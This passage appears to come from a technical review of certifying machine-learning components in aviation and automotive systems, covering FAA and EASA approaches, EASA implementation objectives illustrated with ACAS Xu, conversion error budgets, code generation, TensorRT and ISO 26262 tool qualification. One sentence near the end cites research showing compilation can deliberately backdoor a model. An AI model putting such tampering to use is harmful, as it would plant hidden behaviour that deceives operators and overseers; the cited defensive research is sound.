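The engineers therefore turned to simulation. Their method picks a combination of glide slope and distance from the runway, runs the detector on a simulated image, and records whether it succeeds. A statistical model that takes little compute then estimates the chance of failure for untested combinations, and the method uses that estimate to choose what to test next. Finally, it weights the failures by how often aircraft meet those conditions. After 33 iterations, the estimated probability of failure was 0.0058, or 58 times the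 allowed rate. The engineers had stopped early on purpose, to show what an applicant might do next. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they expected it to meet the target.

An estimate like this covers far more cases than nine flights can. But its accuracy depends on the simulator, which Xwing says flight tests should validate, and the example varied only two conditions.

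### What Collins showed the FAA

Collins Aerospace's function suggests the best cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and Collins chose it for its modest stakes. In *Certifying the Future*, an account of an industry panel, Evans (2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying the goal was "to test the certification path itself". Ford said the company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

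The FAA deals with novel features through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show that a product meets the rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper that described the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, and its test results for accuracy and reliability. The paper also explained how the company had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including the choice of tools and settings. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

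So the FAA learned which training tools Collins had used, but the published account doesn't mention qualifying them. Since the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably run the slow algorithm on any input and compare the answers. They can't check the two runway systems this way, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every photograph of a runway.

An approved issue paper is an agreement about method, so Collins would still need approval for the equipment itself. It is unclear from public sources whether Collins received that approval in 2026.

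### Judging the process or the product

The FAA and the committee writing ARP6983/ED-324, an international standard for machine learning in aviation, disagree about how much such evidence should concern the way a network was developed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. These include the model's accuracy, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

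The sign classifier shows why the FAA might worry. Dmitriev and colleagues accounted for all 23 of their level C objectives without running either network on an aircraft computer. A developer could follow every step of a good process and still install a badly converted network. Some in industry also prefer to judge the product. The AIA, a trade association for US aerospace companies, wants equivalent functions to meet the same safety requirements whether or not they use machine learning.

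The committee presented its position at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the process objectives as a way to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, with more demanding objectives for functions that matter more to safety. The committee also calls its approach performance-based, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests.

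Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, gives the best argument for looking beyond tests, which is that simulations cover a finite number of encounters and so can't guarantee correct behaviour in all of them. How much this matters depends on the assurance level. Xwing's target failure rate is one in 10,000, and catching a failure that rare takes about 30,000 tests, which is feasible in a good simulator. For a catastrophic failure, Xwing's hazard analysis allows a rate of one in a billion, which would take three billion tests.

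Mathematical proof examines the product and can cover every input, but someone has to define "every input". Liu, an engineer at Collins, describes the usual shortcut in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, which is to take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination. Real measurements are correlated, so many of those combinations never occur. Air pressure falls with height, for example, so a failure found at cruising altitude with sea-level pressure outside would be of no use to a regulator. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. This removes many impossible combinations, but the region still depends on which data the developers collected.

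The FAA's own list has the same problem. One characteristic on it is data completeness, which means the data must cover the whole range of valid inputs. To establish this, testers need records of what data the developers collected and how. These records are evidence about the process, and testers can't get the same information by examining the deployed network.

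## European implementation objectives and the collision-avoidance network

The FAA wants applicants to concentrate on the deployed system. EASA also wants evidence about the steps between the trained model and that system. In a 2021 project with Daedalean, a company working on visual landing guidance, EASA called it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move out of the development environment. Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, published in March 2024, turns this requirement into 13 objectives, with LM-06 covering the learning stage and IMP-01 to IMP-12 covering implementation.

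The objectives are easier to follow with an example network, and European researchers have repeatedly used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance function for uncrewed aircraft.

### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu steers an aircraft away from others that come too close. The original version looks up each decision in a set of tables. According to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, the tables need about 2 GB of memory. The software must also interpolate between their entries, and the wrong interpolation method can cause a collision. A set of 45 small neural networks can replace the tables and needs only about 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

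That works out at about 67 kilobytes per network, which is room for at most 17,000 weights of 32 bits.

The tables give testers a reference answer for any encounter they invent, which testers of the two runway systems did not have. EASA normally wants test data to be real where possible, but it allows a surrogate model, which approximates a calculation that takes more computing, to be tested entirely on data from that calculation. A network that approximates a table seems to qualify as a surrogate model.

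In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used ACAS Xu to develop an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. They followed the process that aviation's joint working group on machine learning was then drafting, and warned that parts of the argument might have to change to fit the final standard. One design for ACAS Xu surrounds the networks with a safety net, a conventional component that guarantees safety throughout the operating domain. Something similar may be necessary, because EASA will not at first accept machine learning components that contain level A or B items.

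### Setting the tolerance before converting anything

Under IMP-01, the applicant writes down requirements for the inference model's memory, processing power, worst-case running time and expected score on the test set. The requirements also include a tolerance, the largest acceptable difference between the inference model's outputs and the trained model's. A team that chose the tolerance after seeing the differences would be tempted to pick one that the inference model already met.

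For ACAS Xu, the tolerance must account for which advisory is chosen as well as for the scores themselves. Each network scores the possible advisories, and the aircraft follows the one with the best score. If conversion moves no score by more than ε, the best advisory can change only if the top two scores were originally within 2ε of each other. With ε = 0.001, for example, a lead of more than 0.002 for the best score is safe. A team can therefore run the trained networks on many encounters, count how often the lead is smaller than 2ε, and tighten the tolerance if that happens too often.

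The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks makes the next decision. Even a swap between two nearly tied advisories can therefore change which network is used next, and the two versions may diverge for the rest of the encounter. Testers would need to compare whole encounters as well as single inputs.

The applicant then validates these requirements and the description of the trained model (IMP-02), and passes any new requirements to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system (IMP-03). For example, the safety engineers have to know if the target processor needs half a second for each decision.

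IMP-04 requires the applicant to identify every transformation of the model after training, check its effect on behaviour and performance, and record the software and hardware that carried it out. The record must also state any assumptions and limits. These would include an exporter supporting only some types of layer, or a converter expecting images of a fixed size.

### Optimisations that go back to the learning stage

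EASA allows an optimisation during implementation only if it keeps the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the tolerance set under IMP-01. One of its examples is Winograd's method for convolutions, the sliding-filter operations in image networks. Computing two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter directly takes six multiplications, while Winograd's method takes four. The two methods are algebraically equivalent, so their results differ only in rounding.

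An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour falls under LM-06, which requires the applicant to document it and assess its effects as part of training and validation. Examples are pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation.

Such changes go back to the learning stage because the applicant gathers most of the evidence about the model there. Engineers measure its accuracy, its stability under small disturbances, its robustness in bad conditions and its expected performance on new data. If they prune the network afterwards, all of that evidence comes from a different network. The 8-bit ResNet18 that Geyer and colleagues tested gave a different decision from its 32-bit original in about one case in seven, so the original's test results would be a poor guide to it. At the learning stage, the team can also retrain the network to recover lost performance.

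The boundary between the two kinds of optimisation is blurred. EASA lists quantisation as a change for the learning stage, but it also lets implementers choose the arithmetic, "e.g. fixed point format", and moving from floating-point to fixed-point numbers is a form of quantisation. The sensible reading is that implementers can go ahead if measurements show that the fixed-point network stays within tolerance, and otherwise have to send it back. The tolerance recorded under IMP-01 is therefore important, since a generous one would let a substantial change avoid the learning-stage checks.

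### Why graphics processors lack guidance

Under IMP-05, engineers develop the inference model as ordinary airborne software or hardware. For software they follow DO-178C, so its rules on tool qualification apply to the code generators and compilers they use. For hardware, EASA already has guidance on custom chips, reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and commercial off-the-shelf designs. Separate guidance covers multicore processors.

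The existing guidance does not cover GPUs and other AI accelerators. EASA cites very complex interference mechanisms and non-deterministic pipelining as two examples of what it doesn't account for. Interference occurs when programs share a memory or a data path and slow each other down by an amount that depends on what else is running. A pipeline overlaps processing steps in time, and if the chip schedules them differently from run to run, the running time varies. Engineers have to show that a collision-avoidance function always responds in time, so a good average running time is not enough.

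The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, doesn't seem to fill the gap. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE classify graphics processors (GPUs), along with sensors and memory devices, as "random hardware". That category suits a chip that occasionally breaks, but not a GPU that works correctly and adds numbers in a different order.

ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its networks are small enough for an ordinary processor. In a fully connected network, each weight is multiplied once per decision, so 17,000 weights require about 17,000 multiplications and as many additions. Even if each pair took 100 clock cycles, which would be very slow, a processor running at one billion cycles a second would finish in under two milliseconds.

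### Checking the inference model

The remaining objectives concern the evidence that the inference model still behaves as it should. Under IMP-06, the property preservation requirement, the applicant lists the properties that must still hold after every conversion, and then verifies that they do. For ACAS Xu, a property might be that the networks never advise a turn towards an intruder flying alongside. EASA expects applicants to need special methods such as formal proof, though a property proved for the trained model can stop holding once a real processor rounds the numbers.

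Under IMP-07, the applicant should compare the training platform with the one used for verification, including their mathematical libraries, and assess whether the differences could matter. An applicant who verifies all the model's properties on the target platform can skip this. Verifying on the target is surely the better option for 45 tiny networks, because running a few million test encounters there takes little effort, while analyzing every difference between two mathematical libraries could take months.

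The applicant next runs the inference model on the test set and explains any difference from the trained model's score (IMP-08). The applicant then tests stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10), largely repeating tests already done on the trained model. IMP-11 requires testing the inference model against the written requirements, first on the target platform and then with the rest of the subsystem connected, including the sensors. These tests can reveal faults that no comparison of the two models would find, such as a sensor that reports angles in degrees to a network trained on radians.

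IMP-12 requires the applicant to confirm that the checking is complete. This includes testing performance for every pair of operating conditions. Suppose seven parameters describe an encounter and engineers divide each into ten ranges. The 21 pairs of parameters give 2,100 combinations to cover, compared with ten million for all seven parameters at once. Testing pairs is therefore practical, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

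### From exact copies to an error budget

None of these objectives specifies how closely the two models must match. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) interprets the draft standard strictly and describes "semantics preservation" as the main implementation objective. This means that the target should exactly reproduce the model's behavior in the training framework.

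Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, show how much "exactly" can involve in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They distinguish four levels of description. The most abstract contains only mathematical formulas. The next adds the number formats and defines what happens when a result doesn't fit, as when 1 is added to an 8-bit integer holding 127. The third fixes the order of every addition and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential. The most detailed specifies the hardware units and the rounding. At this level, even a compiler's decision to move an intermediate value from a register to memory can matter, because some registers hold more digits than memory does.

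To produce identical outputs, the applicant would have to reverse-engineer the training framework's calculations and reproduce them exactly on the aircraft's processor. The result would apply to only one version of the framework, which changes regularly. Valot and colleagues report that earlier attempts at bit-accurate replication took a lot of work because running the trained model involves so many components.

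They propose an error budget instead. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the inference model's. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

Their main example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test set was 0.55, and the designers allowed 1.0. That leaves about 0.44, rounded down, for any error added by converting the trained model into the inference model. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.44, the inference model's error on the test set can't exceed 0.99.

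The designers also had other requirements, each with its own limit on the difference. The strictest limit came from R², the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for. The requirement was 0.83 and the trained model reached 0.841, so by the paper's formula the difference could be at most 0.008. A second network, which estimates the loads on a helicopter, had a limit of 0.015.

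Valot and colleagues then ran both networks in several number formats. The results in the 32-bit row come from an embedded PowerPC processor, and the others from an Intel server.

| Number format | Weight network: largest difference (limit 0.008) | Load network: largest difference (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
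| bfloat16 | 0.02 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01 (fails) |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 (fails) | 0.1 (fails) |

(Two verdicts for the load network are odd, since 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The paper may have cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.)

Both 16-bit floating-point formats take the same amount of memory, but bfloat16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision, so describing the conversion only as "16-bit" would be inadequate. The weight network also ran in 64-bit arithmetic, where it still differed from the 32-bit original by 0.0000006. More precise arithmetic calculates the same formula more accurately, but it doesn't reproduce the original's rounding.

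The formula for R² is too generous, however, because it uses the trained model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel out. For example, a model with errors of +1 and −1 on two inputs has an average error of 0 and a mean squared error of 1. If conversion pushes each answer another 0.1 away from the truth, the mean squared error rises to 1.21, but the paper's formula would allow for a rise to only 1.01. Using the average absolute error instead would be safe. With the published figures, this would reduce the weight network's limit from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit version would still pass by a factor of several thousand, while 16-bit floating point would be borderline. Conversion errors probably don't line up with the model's own errors like this in practice, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on that assumption.

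An advantage of the method is that the designers compare the trained model with the truth, while the implementers only have to compare two models with each other. The second comparison needs no labelled data, so the implementers can use any inputs, including ones chosen to expose differences between the models. Valot and colleagues note that the test set, which IMP-08 relies on, may not be the right choice for this comparison. Their own experiments still used it for simplicity, with 4,288 samples for one network and 2,000 for the other. The largest difference on those samples may not be the largest possible, and they leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

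The method also works for networks that choose between options. The implementers try a range of tolerances and calculate, for each one, the lowest accuracy that score changes of that size could produce. They then pick the largest tolerance that still meets the accuracy requirement. This would work for ACAS Xu, where the tables would supply the correct choices.

### Turning the network into C code

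A trained network still has to be turned into a program that can run on the aircraft. ACETONE, a research tool from Toulouse, generates C code from a description of the network, and avionics engineers already know how to review, compile and test C. ACETONE also makes the running time predictable. ANITI's *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023) describes how restrictions on the software and hardware allow an analysis program called OTAWA to calculate a worst-case execution time from the compiled code. Timing a few thousand runs can't establish this maximum, because the slowest case might not be among them.

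The ACETONE team tested the tool on ACAS Xu and three other networks, including the image classifier AlexNet, and compared it with two existing tools, Keras2C and uTVM. ACETONE met avionics requirements, but according to ANITI its convolutional layers "were not really efficient". This doesn't affect ACAS Xu, whose networks have no convolutions, but it matters for image networks, which spend most of their time on them.

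Valot and colleagues used two code generators, ACETONE and onnx2c, for the load network. On the PowerPC processor, the outputs of both tools' code stayed within 0.0000007 of the trained model's. They compiled all the generated code without optimisation, which keeps the compiler from rearranging the arithmetic but makes the program slower. The slowdown is acceptable for a small network.

The weight network was harder to implement because it contains LSTM layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, and none of the open-source code generators the team considered supported them. The team rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and used SCADE's code generator. A person copying a design can make mistakes that a program wouldn't, so the team relied mainly on comparing the rebuilt network with the trained model to catch them.

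The team exported both networks from the training framework Keras to ONNX and, even where the layers were supported, had to adjust each file before a generator would accept it. Valot and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a transformed model is still equivalent to the original unless someone has reviewed both, the tool has a long enough record in service, or the tool is qualified. Their measurements provide a fourth option by checking the tool's output, though only on a sample of inputs.

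ONNX itself is part of the difficulty. Each operation in an ONNX file has a name and a version number that a reader can use to look up its definition, but according to Valot and colleagues, the definitions sometimes lack critical details. The format records the type of number each operation uses, but not what should happen when a result is too large for that type. Two code generators could therefore both follow the specification and produce programs that give different results.

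The SONNX working group has started to define a safety-related profile of ONNX, with a more formal definition of each operation. If it succeeds, applicants could show that a code generator follows the profile, rather than that it agrees with one version of Keras. The profile would also make IMP-02 more meaningful, because engineers can hardly validate a model description that leaves some results undefined.

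All of this suits ACAS Xu unusually well. Its networks need only a few kinds of operation, which a profile can define completely and a generator can translate simply. Their sums are short, so fixing the order of the additions slows the program only slightly. The whole program fits on a processor that existing guidance covers. A large image network loses most of these advantages because it needs more kinds of layer and may be too slow without optimised kernels and parallel hardware, which make its rounding and running time hard to predict.

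### What a new processor or training framework reopens

Approved systems change over time as manufacturers stop making processors and software suppliers release new versions. EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved model and lists the objectives that apply again after each.

| Change | Data objectives | Learning objectives | Implementation objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New installation, such as another airport | DM-01 to DM-08 | LM-04 to LM-16 | IMP-02 to IMP-12 |
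| New function | DM-01 to DM-08 | LM-01 to LM-16 | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |
| New development environment, such as a newer training framework | DM-08 | LM-01 to LM-16 | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |
| New inference platform | DM-08 | LM-16 | IMP-01 to IMP-12 |

The applicant can use the earlier project's records to take credit for the objectives that don't reopen. DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 always apply, because their purpose is to confirm that the other checks are complete.

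If an operator moved ACAS Xu to a new processor, the evidence about its training would therefore stay valid, but the applicant would have to go through all 12 implementation objectives again. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude more generally that earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over to a new platform. The measurements on the Raspberry Pi boards seem to support this, since changing only the kernel library altered every output.

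The table is based on the assumption that LM-06 needs no new work when the platform changes. This holds if the new processor runs the model in the same number format. If the new processor supports only 8-bit arithmetic and the old one used 32-bit arithmetic, the team would have to quantise the network, and the change would go back to the learning stage.

A new version of the training framework requires more work because the company must revisit every learning and implementation objective, and only the data work stays largely intact. The company can avoid this by keeping the old weights, since the approved model doesn't change until someone retrains it.

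EASA also considers models that an applicant buys. Some are trained models, which the applicant has to convert. Others are inference models that the seller has already converted and verified on some platform. IMP-01 to IMP-05 don't apply to these inference models, but IMP-06 to IMP-11 do. The applicant must therefore verify that conversion preserved the model's properties, perhaps without having seen the model before conversion. EASA doesn't explain how to do this. The applicant could ask the seller for a comparison of the model before and after conversion, or could write its own list of properties and test the inference model against them.

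### The standing of the rules

The concept paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the agency had already done this for several manufacturers and suppliers. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give applicants an agreed industry method. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers aircraft and air traffic systems with models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It can't be used for functions above level C, and it doesn't cover information security or human factors. According to Valot and colleagues, developers first design and verify the trained model, then implement it and verify that the target reproduces it correctly. This means they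 don't have to repeat all the design-stage verification on the target.

The first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. It is unclear whether the final standard has been published. A second issue is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

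Europe is developing formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the public had three months to comment, and that a second proposal in 2026 would fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

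In a paper for a regional aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and didn't mention a second one. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains, which the second proposal was to cover.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems as the main additions and mentions no change to the implementation objectives. Issue 03 was still a proposal in September 2026, so an applicant planning a conversion then would have had to work from the objectives in Issue 02.

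## Compilers and runtimes in cars

The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to run as plain C code on an ordinary processor. A self-driving car has to run much larger networks on images from several cameras, many times a second, so carmakers use GPUs and kernels tuned for them. NVIDIA sells a car computer for this purpose, DRIVE AGX, with an operating system called DriveOS. DriveOS includes TensorRT, which converts a trained network and runs it in the car.

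NVIDIA's developer guide for DriveOS (2026) describes two phases, in which a deep-learning compiler called the builder turns the network into a file called an engine, and a runtime in the car then loads and runs it. The builder is a development tool and the runtime is part of the product, so ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has different rules for them.

### How the builder changes a network

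The builder makes a network faster partly by fusing operations. In image networks, a convolution is often followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a spread and rescales the result. For a single weight of 0.5, a mean of 1, a spread of 2, a scale factor of 3 and an offset of 0.1, the two operations together give

3 × (0.5x − 1) / 2 + 0.1 = 0.75x − 1.4

The builder can compute 0.75 and −1.4 in advance, so the engine runs one operation instead of two. The rounding may differ slightly. The trained weight of 0.5 also no longer appears in the engine, so engineers can't check an engine by looking for the original weights.

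The builder also used to have some control over number formats. In version 10, alternative implementations of a layer could "even run at different precisions", according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that since version 11 the model must specify the precision of every value and the builder must follow it. Developers can still let the GPU multiply 32-bit numbers in TF32, a format that keeps only about three decimal digits.

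On NVIDIA's Thor car chip, the safety version of the runtime now supports eight-bit and four-bit floating-point numbers. The four-bit format has no codes for infinity or "not a number", which ordinary floating-point arithmetic uses to mark an overflow or an undefined result. NVIDIA therefore had to define separately how the runtime handles these errors.

The builder chooses kernels by timing the available ones on the target GPU and keeping those that make the whole engine fastest. If two kernels take 1.00 and 1.01 milliseconds, a little background activity on the chip can make the slower one appear faster. Ten layers with one such near tie each would allow 1,024 different engines. Different kernels can round differently, so NVIDIA warns that two builds of the same model typically don't give bit-identical results.

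A TensorRT engine keeps its kernels after it is built. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, a participant replied that the same engine should give the same output for the same input. A team can repeat a build by saving the builder's choices in a timing cache. But NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance* describes the cache as specific to the device and software versions, so a team can't rely on it after an upgrade.

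Test results apply only to the engine file that was tested. A team that tests one engine and then rebuilds it for production may ship an engine it has never tested. Upgrading to version 11.0.1 requires a rebuild, and therefore new tests, because its safety runtime accepts only engines produced by the 11.0.1 builder.

### What the certificates cover

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), the reverse of aviation's lettering. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's DRIVE OS 5.2 to ASIL B. According to NVIDIA, TÜV SÜD later certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D.

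That later certificate doesn't mean carmakers could use TensorRT for every ASIL D function. In release notes for DriveOS 6.0.9, NVIDIA (2023) reported a bug in which the TensorRT safety runtime failed to block applications running in ASIL D mode, and planned to block them in the next release. NVIDIA (2025) has since described DriveOS as certified "up to ASIL D", so some components may have lower ratings. Self Driving Cars 360 describes Halos Core, the next generation of DriveOS, as compliant with ASIL D and including "safety-certified support" for TensorRT, but that phrase doesn't specify TensorRT's own level.

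It is unclear from public documents whether TÜV SÜD also assessed the builder. In its July 2026 release notes, NVIDIA (2026) lists the safety runtime, header files and documentation in the safety package for the car, but no builder. The builder comes in development packages, some of which also include a "proxy" version of the safety runtime that NVIDIA says is not certified. NVIDIA refers customers to a separate safety manual for its tools, which suggests that it treats the builder as a tool to qualify rather than as part of the certified product.

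The July 2026 safety package has only "limited support", and NVIDIA warns that it may cause build errors, runtime errors or degraded accuracy. Some models that use sines or cosines may fail to load. As a workaround, NVIDIA suggests using the uncertified proxy, which helps with development but not with a car on the road.

Under NVIDIA's 2023 notes, the carmaker is responsible for deciding whether the product suits the planned application and for doing the necessary testing. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects its partners' systems. For hardware, the accreditation body ANAB (2025) describes the method as a document review against NVIDIA's own safety requirements. A document review would probably not reveal an incorrectly compiled kernel.

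### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 tells developers how to decide whether a tool needs qualification. Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, explains that they first rate its tool impact (TI). TI1 applies if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise the rating is TI2. They then rate tool error detection (TD), which is their confidence that something in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 covers everything else. Together the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

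| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, developers can cite a record of successful use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, validate it with tests, or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The choice depends on the TCL and the ASIL.

Siemens notes that the TCL also depends on how developers use a tool, so the same tool can get different levels in different projects. NVIDIA's *Software Tool Usage Analysis* gives examples from a process for software in the Ada language. A program that writes skeleton code gets TI2 because it could introduce an error, and TD1 because engineers verify the finished code the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. The result is TCL1. The compiler could also introduce an error, but it gets TD3 because mathematical proofs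 replace some of the unit tests. A proof about source code can't reveal an error that the compiler adds afterwards, so the compiler's level is TCL3.

NVIDIA also puts a program that measures test coverage at TCL3, although such a program can only miss errors, not introduce them. DO-330 would usually put it at TQL-5.

### What random testing finds

Knowing what compiler errors look like helps in judging how likely a team is to notice a builder's errors. Researchers find compiler errors by generating random networks, compiling them, and comparing the results with those from another compiler or from the uncompiled network. The networks have to be valid. If one multiplies two matrices with incompatible sizes, for example, the compiler rejects it and the test reveals little.

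NNSmith, published in 2023, generates valid networks. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes it as working from a grammar, a set of rules for combining operations. But a valid network may never trigger a given optimisation, because optimisations often apply only to certain arrangements of operations. The paper's tool, OATest, therefore collects suitable arrangements from the compilers' existing tests. It collected 942 for the 65 optimisations in TVM, an open-source compiler, and 2,116 for the 46 in ONNX Runtime.

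Another difficulty is that random tests keep finding known bugs. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) presents Reprise, a tool designed to avoid this. Reprise found 25 distinct bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, and maintainers have fixed or acknowledged 19 of them. Fifteen of the 25 cause a crash during compilation, which a team would notice. The other ten are silent errors, where compilation succeeds but the compiled network gives wrong results. Most of the 25 bugs are in code for particular chips. For example, six of the eight in TVM involve GPU scheduling or code generation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

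One of the silent errors involves softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so PyTorch's compiler replaces their sum with 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum may come out as 0.99999994. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the original network outputs 0 and the compiled one outputs 1. The compiled network's answer is mathematically correct, but it differs from the answer of the model the engineers tested. When the computed sum is exactly 1, both versions agree, so a short comparison could miss the bug.

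The 40% is a share of the bugs that one tool found, so it doesn't measure how often compiled networks go wrong in service. The study also didn't test TensorRT, but NVIDIA warned in its 2023 notes that running large batches on a separate accelerator in its car chip "may produce incorrect outputs". A silent compiler fault also affected Anthropic's Claude in 2025. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that compilation can also be used to tamper with a model deliberately.

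### Rating the builder with and without target tests

Suppose a carmaker uses TensorRT for a pedestrian detector. An error in TensorRT's builder could change the compiled model, so the builder's tool impact is TI2. If the team tests only the trained model in PyTorch and then takes the car on ordinary test drives, it could easily miss a silent error. Tool error detection is therefore TD3, which together with TI2 gives a tool confidence level of TCL3.

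Quadros (2023), in *Software on wheels*, says conventional compilers generally end up at TCL3 as well, and that qualifying one can take several person-years. Arm, the chip designer, qualifies its compiler for customers by freezing a version every few years and supporting it for a long time. TensorRT changes faster. Its DriveOS edition went from version 8.6 in November 2023 to 11.0 in July 2026. A carmaker would also need NVIDIA's help to assess how NVIDIA developed the builder.

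Suppose the team also runs the finished engine on the target hardware with thousands of recorded images and compares its outputs with those of the trained model on a conventional processor. This should expose any fault that affects ordinary images, so TD2 becomes a reasonable rating. The builder then drops to TCL2, which still requires qualification.

The choice of measure affects how much the comparison reveals. NVIDIA's release notes use cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. A fault that doubled every output would still score 1, so the team should also check the size of the differences.

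For some object detectors, part of the output from the July 2026 release falls below NVIDIA's threshold of 0.95. The cause is again near ties, where small numerical differences change which detections the network selects. NVIDIA says the most confident detections remain accurate and recommends evaluating those or the whole application's accuracy. That makes sense if two almost identical boxes have swapped places, but a half-hidden pedestrian may well be one of the less confident detections, so the team should also match the boxes from both versions and check any that disappear.

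NVIDIA plans to add a reference checker that tests kernels individually. It will run each compiled kernel on the target board with boundary cases and compare the output with an independent calculation on a conventional processor. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the checker will identify the affected layer. Boundary cases are more likely than road images to trigger rare faults. But kernel tests alone would probably miss a fault like the softmax bug, where the compiler removes a calculation and every remaining kernel works correctly, so the team would still need to compare whole networks.

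Such checks matter more since TensorRT 11. Earlier versions could check a network against a fixed list of permitted operations before building it, but NVIDIA removed this step because it rejected some networks that the builder could handle. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, only the builder now limits what a safety engine may contain, although a separate tool still checks the kernels' code.

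The team might argue that kernel tests and whole-network comparisons justify TD1, which would remove the need for qualification. The definitions of high and medium confidence contain no numbers, so the choice between TD1 and TD2 is a matter of judgement. NVIDIA's Ada analysis assigns TD2 to a tool that estimates memory use, because integration testing offers "some confidence, but not absolute confidence" that the estimates are right. Comparisons on a sample of images also give only partial confidence, so TD2 seems easier to defend. To justify TD1, the carmaker would have to verify the engine on the target as thoroughly as if it knew nothing about how the engine was made.

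A commenter on Iskande's article supports using output checks to improve a tool's TD rating. The commenter adds that the next edition of IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, may make this option more explicit.

A training framework has no reference output to check against. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warned that several machine learning tools, including training frameworks, might be classified as TCL2 or TCL3 because other activities are unlikely to catch their errors.

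### Newer standards for AI

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a wrongly compiled kernel, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians at night. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI specifically. NVIDIA lists all three as a basis for its safety case (an assurance case for the vehicle).

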